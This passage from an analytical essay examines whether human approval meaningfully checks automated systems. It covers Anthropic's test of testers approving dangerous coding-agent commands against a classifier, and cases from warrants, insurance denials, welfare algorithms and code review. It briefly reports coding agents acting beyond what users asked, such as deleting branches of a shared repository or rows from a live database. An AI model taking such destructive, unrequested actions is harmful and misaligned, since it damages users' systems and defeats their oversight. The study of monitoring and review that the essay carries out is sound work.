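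Some of the fall may occur because the testers who reach later prompts are mostly those who click without reading, since they get through more prompts than people who read. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If half the testers are careful and catch 30% of dangerous commands, while the other half catch 4%, together they catch 17% early on. If nearly everyone who gets past 50 prompts is a fast clicker, the rate at that stage is close to 5%, even though no individual has become less careful. To rule this out, the vendor would have had to decide at random, before each session, whether the dangerous command came early or late, and make sure that slow readers reached the late ones too.

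### What the testers had to lose

The testers had little reason to protect a system that wasn't theirs. Some may have noticed the command but approved it to get on with the task, reasoning that a test environment was disposable. Their approval would count as a miss in the study, though the same people might have refused the command on a computer holding their own work.

Research on rewards suggests that a personal stake would help, but probably not enough to close the gap. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than others. When reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. The students predicting maths scores also had money at stake, but still did not correct the large errors.

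Other features of the study probably made the testers look better than developers are in practice. They knew someone was evaluating them. The dangerous command was also easy to recognize. By contrast, the agent that deleted branches of a shared repository was trying to follow an instruction, so its request would have looked like part of the job. Each tester also saw one dangerous command in a single session, while a developer may go weeks without seeing any.

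The testers' experience also matters. They are described as professional testers in Anthropic's article and as developers in the caption on its chart, which Willison reproduced on his weblog. A person who seldom uses a command line might approve a destructive command even after reading it carefully. The published figures don't separate experienced developers from other participants, so they can't show how much of the failure was due to ignorance rather than inattention.

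Anthropic's stake in the result is a reason to ask for the missing details. It hasn't given the share of harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each refused in this experiment. A fair comparison needs this false-alarm rate as well as the share of dangerous commands caught, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of them. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since most of Gusto's sessions ran without a refusal. A list of the dangerous commands would also let outsiders judge how obvious they were. Willison points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

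Even so, these objections are unlikely to reverse the ranking. With 1,053 testers, chance would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, and the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode. The result is good evidence that people catch few dangerous commands when they answer a stream of prompts on a task they don't much care about, but weaker evidence of the exact rate for developers guarding their own systems.

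Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where users had something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

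This comparison has different weaknesses. Users picked their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, a smaller share of its flagged sessions would be harmful even if the agent did just as much damage. Manual sessions probably also included commands that nobody saw, because standing rules let some commands run without a prompt. Some of the harm in those sessions may therefore have come from standing rules rather than poor review.

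### Reviewers who do stop things

Reviewers do sometimes refuse what they should. The radiologists who overrode an AI tool in about 2% of scans were usually right, and Claude Code users who approve nearly every command reject many of Claude's plans. In July 2026, during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an open-source maintainer refused a harmful contribution.

These reviewers had advantages that the paid testers lacked. Radiologists spend much longer on each case than developers spend on a prompt. Maintainers are responsible for their projects and have to live with whatever they accept. The flight simulator experiment suggests that having nothing else to do at the time is another advantage.

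None of these examples gives a catch rate, though. One maintainer's refusal shows that a person can stop a harmful change, but not how many others would have accepted it. The contrary evidence is enough to reject the claim that human review never works, and it gives some idea of when it might. It doesn't show that people can review that way at the speed and volume of a coding agent.

### A field study that could settle it

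Evidence is still missing on how often people catch an agent's dangerous requests in their own work, and how that changes with the number of requests. A company could measure this by randomly assigning developers who use manual approval to see about five, twenty or eighty requests a day, while software decided the rest. Occasionally, at a random point in the day, a dangerous command would replace a real request. As in Anthropic's experiment, only the text would change, and neither approving nor refusing it would affect the developer's files.

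The dangerous commands would have to be very rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. A developer who answers 80 requests a day sees about 1,600 in a month, so seeding one dangerous command a month would keep the share below 0.1%. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands at low volume and 12% at high volume, the researchers would need about 775 seeded commands in each of the two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. At one a month for each person, the study would need about 130 developers for a year, and somewhat more to allow for testing the same people repeatedly.

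The researchers should also record how many harmless commands each person refuses and how long they spend on each request. They should run the classifier on the same commands, both harmless and harmful, and report its false alarms too. Another group could receive few requests but have to explain what each command does before approving it, which would test something close to Schulman's rule. Experiments on reviewers' working conditions are feasible outside the laboratory. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) is the published plan for a randomised trial that changes the order of cases in breast cancer screening.

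If the results showed that developers caught most dangerous commands at five requests a day but few at eighty, volume would be the main problem, and software that passes only a few requests to people would solve much of it. If they caught few even at five, Green's doubts would extend to skilled people with time to spare. If only those who had to explain the command did well, Schulman would have been right to ask for more than a click, and companies would have to decide whether the protection was worth the extra time.

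An outside team should choose the commands and hold the data, because the companies that can insert test prompts also sell the agents. Participants would have to agree to the tests beforehand and would probably watch for them at first, so the researchers could discard the first month or two of results.

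## What happened where a human signature was required

The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment had no duty to the owner of the system they were using. Judges, doctors and civil servants are accountable for what they sign, and their mistakes can leave a stranger homeless or dead. If duty keeps people attentive, these professionals should examine requests far more carefully than someone clicking through prompts. The best-documented case does not involve AI.

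### Search warrants in Utah

American police usually need a judge's permission to search a home. An officer submits a sworn statement of the evidence, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it gives good reason to expect the search to uncover evidence of a crime. The judge is independent of the police and free to refuse, which is a stronger position than most reviewers of AI systems have.

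Police in Utah can file warrant applications electronically. The system records when the officer submits each application and when the judge opens and approves it, according to Utah Public Radio's *Most Utah Warrants Approved In Less Than 3 Minutes*. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications that nearly 120 judges and magistrates reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020. The judges approved over 93% on first submission and over 98% in the end. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) reports that judges approved more than 3,000 applications in under a minute.

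The approval rate alone proves little. Officers learn what judges expect and may not file weak applications, prosecutors check some applications first, and the legal standard is low.

The speed is harder to explain. Connor Boyack, president of the Libertas Institute, a think tank that obtained some of the same data, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that judges might be able to review a very short or simple application in 30 seconds, but that they had approved multi-page accounts of lengthy investigations just as quickly. At 250 words a minute, a judge needs eight minutes just to read a 2,000-word affidavit.

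After accounting for the length and complexity of the applications, de Figueiredo and his co-authors concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished reading at least half of those they approved. Judges they interviewed offered innocent explanations: drink-driving warrants may need less analysis, some affidavits repeat text or contain unnecessary language, and a judge may already have read an earlier version. The result held after the researchers allowed for each of these.

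They also read a random sample of the warrants and found that judges had approved some that were unconstitutionally vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors. These examples show that bad applications got through, but not what share of them judges caught.

The study doesn't conclude that judges approve everything unread, and some applications went through several revisions before approval. Within the same district, some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve than their colleagues, and some took seven times as long. Differences that large probably reflect the judges as well as the applications, unless officers were taking their weaker cases to lenient judges. Members of the Utah judiciary dispute the conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*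 (2026).

Warrant proceedings were already short before electronic filing. In a 1985 study that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, researchers observed 84 proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

A judge faces few consequences for approving a warrant in a hurry. If another court later finds the warrant invalid, prosecutors can often still use the evidence if the police relied on it in good faith. Judges also have other cases waiting and may want to stay on good terms with the police. By 2019, some groups wanted Utah to require judges to explain their warrant approvals in writing, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2019).

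Careful reading also has limits. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home. The judge who approved the raid had reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in twelve minutes. A slower judge might have noticed that the affidavit offered little or no evidence to justify entering without knocking. But according to de Figueiredo and his co-authors, police had also lied under oath to obtain the warrant, and a judge who sees only the affidavit may have no way to detect a lie.

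### Signing in bulk

The American foreclosure scandal of 2010 is harder to explain innocently. In many states, a lender must go to court to take the house of a borrower who has stopped paying. Lenders supported their claims with affidavits in which an employee swore to have personal knowledge of the debt. That year, employees of large mortgage companies admitted under oath that they had signed such affidavits in bulk without checking the files, a practice the press called robo-signing. Several large lenders suspended foreclosures, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement with the federal government and nearly every state.

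The signers had an explicit legal duty because they were swearing to a court, but their employers had organised the work so that nobody could do it honestly. Most of the borrowers had probably fallen behind on their payments, so an unread affidavit usually led to the same result as a careful one. That helps explain how the practice lasted until homeowners' lawyers questioned the signers.

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna face a similar accusation. Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether the treatment on a claim matched the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) cites a ProPublica report that Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, and that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate,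 300,000 requests take about 100 hours to review.

A lawsuit against Cigna alleges that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). If that figure is right, a director who spent 176 hours that month only on these claims would have averaged less than 11 seconds on each, too little time for any doctor to read the patient's records.

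Cigna has called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments. It said that no AI or algorithm powers the process and that the agency that runs Medicare has used similar reviews for many years.

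If the check is that simple, many of the denials may have been correct even though nobody read the file. But that is a better argument for automatic denial than for the doctor's signature. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna's policies promised customers that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. California also requires insurers to investigate claims thoroughly and fairly. Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica he found it hard to imagine a review of a few seconds meeting that standard.

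Nobody outside Cigna knows how often the doctors disagreed with PxDx. The lawsuit alleges that customers won about 80% of their appeals, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure can't show how many of the other denials were wrong.

In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed the class action to proceed. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a court filing from August, the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they were still questioning its witnesses. They asked to extend the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent all affected customers to 29 October 2026. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica described.

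### Caseworkers who rarely disagreed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Staff had a button for rejecting the algorithm's answer. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the algorithm used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender and disability. About 30% of people were placed in the group facing the most serious difficulties, to whom local offices offered little in practice. More than two million people were registered as unemployed when the government began planning the system in 2012.

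Caseworkers could accept or refuse each result. Early statistics suggest that they refused just under one in 100.

Staff rarely refused the system's results, even though 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, according to the government's own evaluation. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low refusal rate mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned a decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited refusals.

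But the refusal rate understates the caseworkers' influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that some worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. They could do this because they entered many of the answers themselves. For example, they had to record an applicant's main obstacle to finding work as one of 22 options. Choosing a different option could change the score, and the result would still count as accepted in the statistics.

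Poland differs from the experiments on automation bias because many caseworkers distrusted the machine but didn't want to contradict it on the record. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, traced the quality of oversight to policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology. Training caseworkers to be more sceptical would have done little where a manager forbade refusals.

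Unemployed people couldn't correct the result either, because the system gave them no right of appeal (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*). The human rights commissioner objected that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use, and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, the government withdrew the system after that ruling, which rested on procedural grounds, so the quality of the caseworkers' review did not decide the case.

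Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. The estimate helps determine how much protection the victim receives. Officers can raise the risk level, but outside auditors have found that officers nearly always keep the one the system assigns, and some women whom it placed at low risk were later killed.

Those deaths show that serious mistakes got through, but not how many of them an attentive officer would have noticed, because such violence is hard for anyone to predict. The agreement rate is also hard to interpret because VioGén calculates the score from questions that police officers answer. An officer who has just recorded the victim's answers may agree with the score because it reflects their own assessment.

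EPV-R, a separate tool in the Basque Country, began as an aid for police and was later used in courts. The EDPS paper reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and that some followed them uncritically. Judges had the authority to disagree with the scores, but those who didn't understand them could make little use of it.

### Target approval in Gaza

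In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalists that they had spent only seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the target was a man.

The military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives.

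Both accounts could be partly true, since a directive can require an examination that officers under pressure don't carry out. The evidence for the short reviews comes from a few anonymous people, whose experience may not reflect the practice of every unit. But if they are right, officers checked only that the target was a man, so even a perfect check would not have protected male civilians. Only the military holds the records that could settle the dispute.

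### How the law separates real review from a token one

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has consented to, but even then the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Because the article applies only to fully automated decisions, an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each one.

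Guidelines from European data protection authorities bar organisations from avoiding the article by "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as quoted in the consultation paper *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The paper adds that meaningful intervention still lacks a full definition.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way round the article. The German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. In this case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

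How often staff agree with an algorithm's score matters legally, even though it doesn't show how carefully they reviewed each case, because near-total agreement suggests that the score determines the outcome. A job centre whose staff changed fewer than 1% of an algorithm's results would find it hard to argue today that people were making the decisions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

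These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Several of the systems described here would fall outside the Act even after those dates. The Act exempts military uses. Poland's algorithm applied simple rules, and the Act's definition of AI may exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still cover them. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither law adequately addresses the quality of oversight. Green made much the same complaint about the policies he surveyed.

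The EDPS paper gives organisations a more practical test, though not a legal interpretation. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer must be able to intervene, have access to the relevant information, be free to override the system, and have "fitting intentions", meaning the aim of preventing harm. The paper separately advises organisations to give reviewers enough time. Time belongs with the four conditions, because Utah's judges had the power to refuse and the affidavit in front of them but spent a median of three minutes.

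Intentions matter because a reviewer can have every formal power and still work towards the wrong goal. The paper's example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records with welfare payments to find people who had supposedly been overpaid. Staff were responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued more than their accuracy.

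Professional duty may not counter such pressure. The EDPS paper also describes experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. An employee with duties to both the public and an employer may favour the employer, who controls their pay and promotion.

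Access to information can also lead to worse decisions. The paper describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a computer's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. Schulman's leash could have the same problem because it relies on the AI to explain its proposals.

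Some American states have written rules for particular signatures. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each claim individually before a health insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Signing a batch of denials unread would clearly break this rule, even if the insurer argued, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its process involves no AI.

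The Arizona rule has the advantage of regulating what the doctor does instead of the type of software. But a doctor who opens each file for five seconds could claim to have reviewed it individually, and a regulator would need evidence to prove otherwise.

### Which records would settle the question

Time records are the easiest evidence to collect, but they give only an upper limit on how long a judge spent reading. If a judge had an application open for 40 seconds and hadn't seen it elsewhere, the judge read it for at most 40 seconds. When an application was open for much longer, the judge may have been doing something else for part of that time. Utah's figures for the year from April 2017 probably include some cases like this, because the average time was about eight minutes although more than half of the approvals took under three.

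Investigators therefore need to know the length of each file as well as the time spent on it, and they need a log of which documents the reviewer opened. If a log showed that Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening any medical records, investigators would know the doctors hadn't read them, but not whether the denials were wrong.

Independent experts can check whether a high approval rate reflects good applications by re-examining a random sample of the approved ones without knowing the first reviewer's decision. Suppose judges receive 10,000 applications, approve 9,800 and correctly refuse 200. Experts then read 500 of the approved applications, mixed with some refused ones.

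If the experts find 40 approvals in the sample of 500 that the judge should have refused, the full 9,800 probably contain about 784, and the judges would have caught 200 of 984 bad applications, or about 20%. If the experts find only one, the approvals probably contain about 20 bad applications, and the judges caught about 91%. The approval rate is 98% in both cases. With only one found in 500, the true catch rate could be as low as 65%, so a serious audit would need a larger sample.

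This method works on decisions already made, whereas seeded test cases have to go in beforehand. It can't expose a lie that looks convincing on paper, as in the Taylor warrant, because auditors would need to compare the file with what happened afterwards. Utah has some of this information because officers report what they find in each search. If searches approved in under a minute found evidence less often than similar searches approved slowly, the quick approvals would look careless. The comparison would have to separate types of warrant, since a blood test for a drunk driver differs from a search of a house.

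For Poland and Spain, researchers would instead need a log of each change made to an answer before the final score, which would reveal caseworkers who quietly steered the result. If officers also recorded their own estimates before seeing the machine's, researchers could tell whether those who agreed with the score had reached it independently or changed their minds to match it.

Outsiders rarely see these records. The Libertas Institute obtained Utah's timestamps through a public-records request. ProPublica first revealed Cigna's internal documents, and customers then had to sue before the company gave their lawyers millions of pages. A law that requires human review could also require organisations to keep such records and give them to an independent auditor, so that nobody has to sue to find out whether the review took place.

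## How much output careful review costs

If doctors had spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 denials that ProPublica reported at Cigna, the reviews would have taken 50,000 hours instead of about 100. An organisation that wants its reviewers to read what they sign has to provide the extra time or produce less. How much less depends on the share of the work that only people can do and on how long they need to find a mistake. Software companies' records are useful for checking this calculation because they cover the months in which AI multiplied the amount of code their staff had to review.

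### The greatest possible speed-up

Patel compared required approval to Amdahl's law, which has a simple formula. Let *s* be the share of the original work that people must still do at their old speed, and let *k* be how many times faster AI does everything else. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*).

As AI gets faster, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can approach 1/*s* but never exceed it. A firm whose approvals take 10% of the original work can therefore never get more than ten times faster. For a limit of 1,000 times, review can take only 0.1% of the original work.

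A firm reaches the limit only if its people spend all their working time reviewing. A developer might spend 36 hours a week writing code and four hours reviewing it. If AI wrote all the code instantly, she could spend all 40 hours reviewing and review ten times as much code. If she still reviews for only four hours, she examines no more code than before, however much AI writes.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week, which limits output to roughly four to seven times its earlier level. The true limit could be higher, because these developers already had AI to write code, and review probably took less of their week before. It could also be lower, because AI hasn't sped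 up every other part of the job.

The formula gives the same limit whether a review is shorter because it is more efficient or because nobody is reading. Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours, including an hour of review, so speeding up everything else can increase output at most ten times. If the reviewer starts approving changes after 36 seconds, review falls to 0.1% of the original ten hours and the limit rises to 1,000 times. But the firm can still produce at most ten times as many changes that someone has examined for an hour.

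Reviewers can save time without being less careful if authors do more of the work beforehand. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Many of these pull requests arrive without a reason for the change, proper testing or anyone who will take responsibility for the code later, so the reviewer has to supply what is missing. Reviewing a well-explained change might take 20 minutes instead of an hour, with no loss of safety. A company can't tell this kind of saving from careless review unless it knows how many mistakes its reviewers catch in a given time.

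### What each minute of review buys

Factory inspectors also have to choose between speed and thoroughness. Research on their work, associated with the engineer Colin Drury, uses an exponential curve:

catch rate = 1 − exp(−*t*/τ),

where *t* is the review time and τ (tau) is a constant for the task. The curve follows from one assumption, that a reviewer who hasn't yet found the mistake has the same chance of finding it in each further second. A reviewer who spends τ on each decision catches 63% of the bad ones. Spending τ again catches 63% of those that remain, for a total of 86%, so each minute buys less than the one before.

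The table below is an illustration. It assumes that τ is five minutes and that the reviewer works six hours a day.

| Review time per decision | Decisions per day | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4,320 | 1.7% |
| 2 minutes | 180 | 33% |
| 5 minutes | 72 | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 36 | 86% |
| 23 minutes | 15 | 99% |

To catch a fraction *c* of mistakes, a reviewer needs to spend τ × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *c*)) on each decision. If τ is five minutes, catching 90% takes about 11.5 minutes per decision, and each further tenfold cut in missed mistakes takes another 11.5 minutes.

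The number of bad decisions a reviewer stops is a poor measure of how safe the process is. If one decision in 100 is bad, the five-second reviewer sees about 43 bad decisions a day, stops fewer than one and passes the other 42. The ten-minute reviewer sees a bad decision about every three days and lets one through about every 20 days. The five-second reviewer still stops more than twice as many per day, because far more bad decisions reach them, so a manager who rewarded refusals would favor the less careful reviewer.

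Careful review also protects people only if unreviewed requests are held back. Suppose 4,320 requests arrive each day and unreviewed ones go ahead. The ten-minute reviewer examines 36 of them, and about 43 bad decisions still get through, no fewer than with the five-second reviewer. Unless the reviewer can pick out the riskiest requests, the gain in safety comes from holding back the other 4,284.

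### What the curve leaves out

A reviewer can't finish reading a long request in five seconds, so the real catch rate at that speed may be zero instead of 1.7%. The curve also climbs towards 100% as review time increases, but more time doesn't expose a lie in a convincing affidavit. If a fifth of mistakes leave no trace in what the reviewer can see, the catch rate can't pass 80%, and a ten-minute review catches 69%.

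Mistakes also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose τ is one minute for half of them and 20 minutes for the rest. After ten minutes the reviewer has caught nearly all the easy ones but only 39% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. Catching 99% takes 78 minutes, which leaves time for four decisions a day instead of 15. Real mistakes probably vary this much, since a misspelt name and a subtle security flaw can appear in the same change.

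The curve covers whether a reviewer finds a mistake, but not what the reviewer does about it. Poland's caseworkers often distrusted the algorithm but accepted its answer anyway. Reviewers can also reject good decisions. The students who predicted maths scores changed most recommendations and made them slightly worse. Extra time might lead reviewers to fix more bad decisions and also to change more good ones.

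τ also isn't constant over a day. A tired reviewer probably needs longer to find the same mistake, and people looking for rare targets tend to stop searching sooner. Most of these omissions understate how much output is lost to careful review. Omitting the effect of good explanations and tests from the author overstates the loss, because they shorten τ.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper doesn't name, provided its records but took no part in the analysis.

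The company met its target in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and accounted for general trends using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Splitting work into smaller pull requests doesn't seem to explain the increase, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

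The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

He and colleagues also separate reviews in which a person wrote a comment from approvals without one. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. If these shares cover the same months as the growth in volume, every 100 pull requests in early 2025 had become 310 by April 2026, divided roughly like this:

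| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. People's capacity for careful review therefore hardly changed, and nearly all of the extra code went through with a silent approval or no human review.

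Engineers at this company had time for far more than three commented reviews a month. They spent that time on other work, mainly producing more code, because the company had set a target for pull requests and none for review. The company could have had more careful review by giving up some of the extra output.

Some silent approvals may have been careful. A reviewer who reads a good change has nothing to write, and an automated reviewer that has already found the small faults leaves less to comment on. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents said their own reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, which fits that explanation. But people who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, possibly because people with the longest queues were the keenest to use it.

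### What "load per reviewer" measures

He et al. report that the load on each reviewer doubled. They divide the growth in pull requests (3.1-fold) by the growth in reviewers (1.5-fold), so the figure includes pull requests that no person reviewed. Human-reviewed pull requests grew about 2.4-fold, so the load from those grew about 1.6-fold.

Neither number measures time spent reviewing. Each pull request was also larger, which adds to the work, while AI summaries and automated comments may have made review quicker. The researchers found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from the first human review to merging. That interval includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

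If each reviewer spent the same total time on review as before, 1.6 times the load would cut a ten-minute review to a little over six minutes. On the illustrative curve, the catch rate for reviewed changes would then fall from 86% to 72%. Including changes that nobody reviewed, the share of all mistakes that people caught would fall from 77% to 49%. Automated reviewers would have had to find about 55% of the mistakes people missed to keep the overall catch rate the same. They may have done so, but the company's records don't show it.

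Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review on public GitHub projects fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026. That is about the same as for code written by people. But they warn that such trends can reverse depending on whether developers who check their own agent's work count as independent reviewers. If they don't, independent review looks much rarer.

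Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied more than 700 companies that introduced coding agents. Afterward, comments per pull request rose 35%, and reviewers asked for changes on nearly twice the share of pull requests, according to UA.News' *Study*. Pull requests also took 49% longer to merge, and the rate at which companies finished planned tasks didn't change significantly. At He and colleagues' company, by contrast, people looked at less of the code and much more of it got through.

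### What flat reverts can show

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. According to He and colleagues, reverts stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share should have risen if the lost review had been stopping many bad changes. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week, an AI-written pull request was 5.3 percentage points more likely than others to be followed by a bug fix from the same author, but also 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature. The developers were busier in general, with no noticeable shift toward repairs.

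The simplest explanation is that the lost review had little value. Before the AI target, half of the pull requests already received only a silent approval. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through automated review and approval. If it chose the safest changes, people stopped reviewing the code that least needed human review. Automated reviewers may also have caught the problems that people would have caught.

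But reverts record only mistakes that somebody notices and chooses to undo, and developers can often patch a fault more easily than remove the whole change. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious fault, and the share of these that human review stops falls from 40% to 20%. Faulty changes that get through then rise from 3% to 4% of all changes, an increase of a third. If only one in ten of those faults leads to a revert, the revert share rises from 0.3% to 0.4%, which a company could easily mistake for chance.

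Growth in the number of pull requests makes the share of reverts harder to interpret. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so there were more reverts but they made up a smaller share of the total. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, more than any other category the researchers classified. He and colleagues had no records of reported faults, so they couldn't tell whether those fixes addressed old problems or new ones.

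Harm also had little time to appear, because the share of AI-written code rose most steeply after November 2025 and the study ended in April 2026. Catalini and colleagues' "counterfeit utility" would still look like success after so few months, and code that nobody understands causes problems only when someone has to change it. The study's results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim, and the data support no stronger conclusion.

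Studies of other companies don't settle the matter. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures from the analytics company Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, took 91% longer to review them and had 9% more bugs. If Faros counted bugs and pull requests in the same way, those teams had far fewer bugs per pull request. Jellyfish, which supplied Chen and Stratton's data, said of an early version of their work that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. Both companies sell tools for measuring developers' work, and their figures can include only faults that someone has found.

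Flat reverts therefore show that merging code with less human review did not quickly break the product. They don't measure what the missing review was worth, so they support neither the claim that it was useless nor the prediction that skipping it will cause serious problems later.

### From code written to software released

If review limits output, the gains from AI should shrink between writing code and delivering it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

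| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

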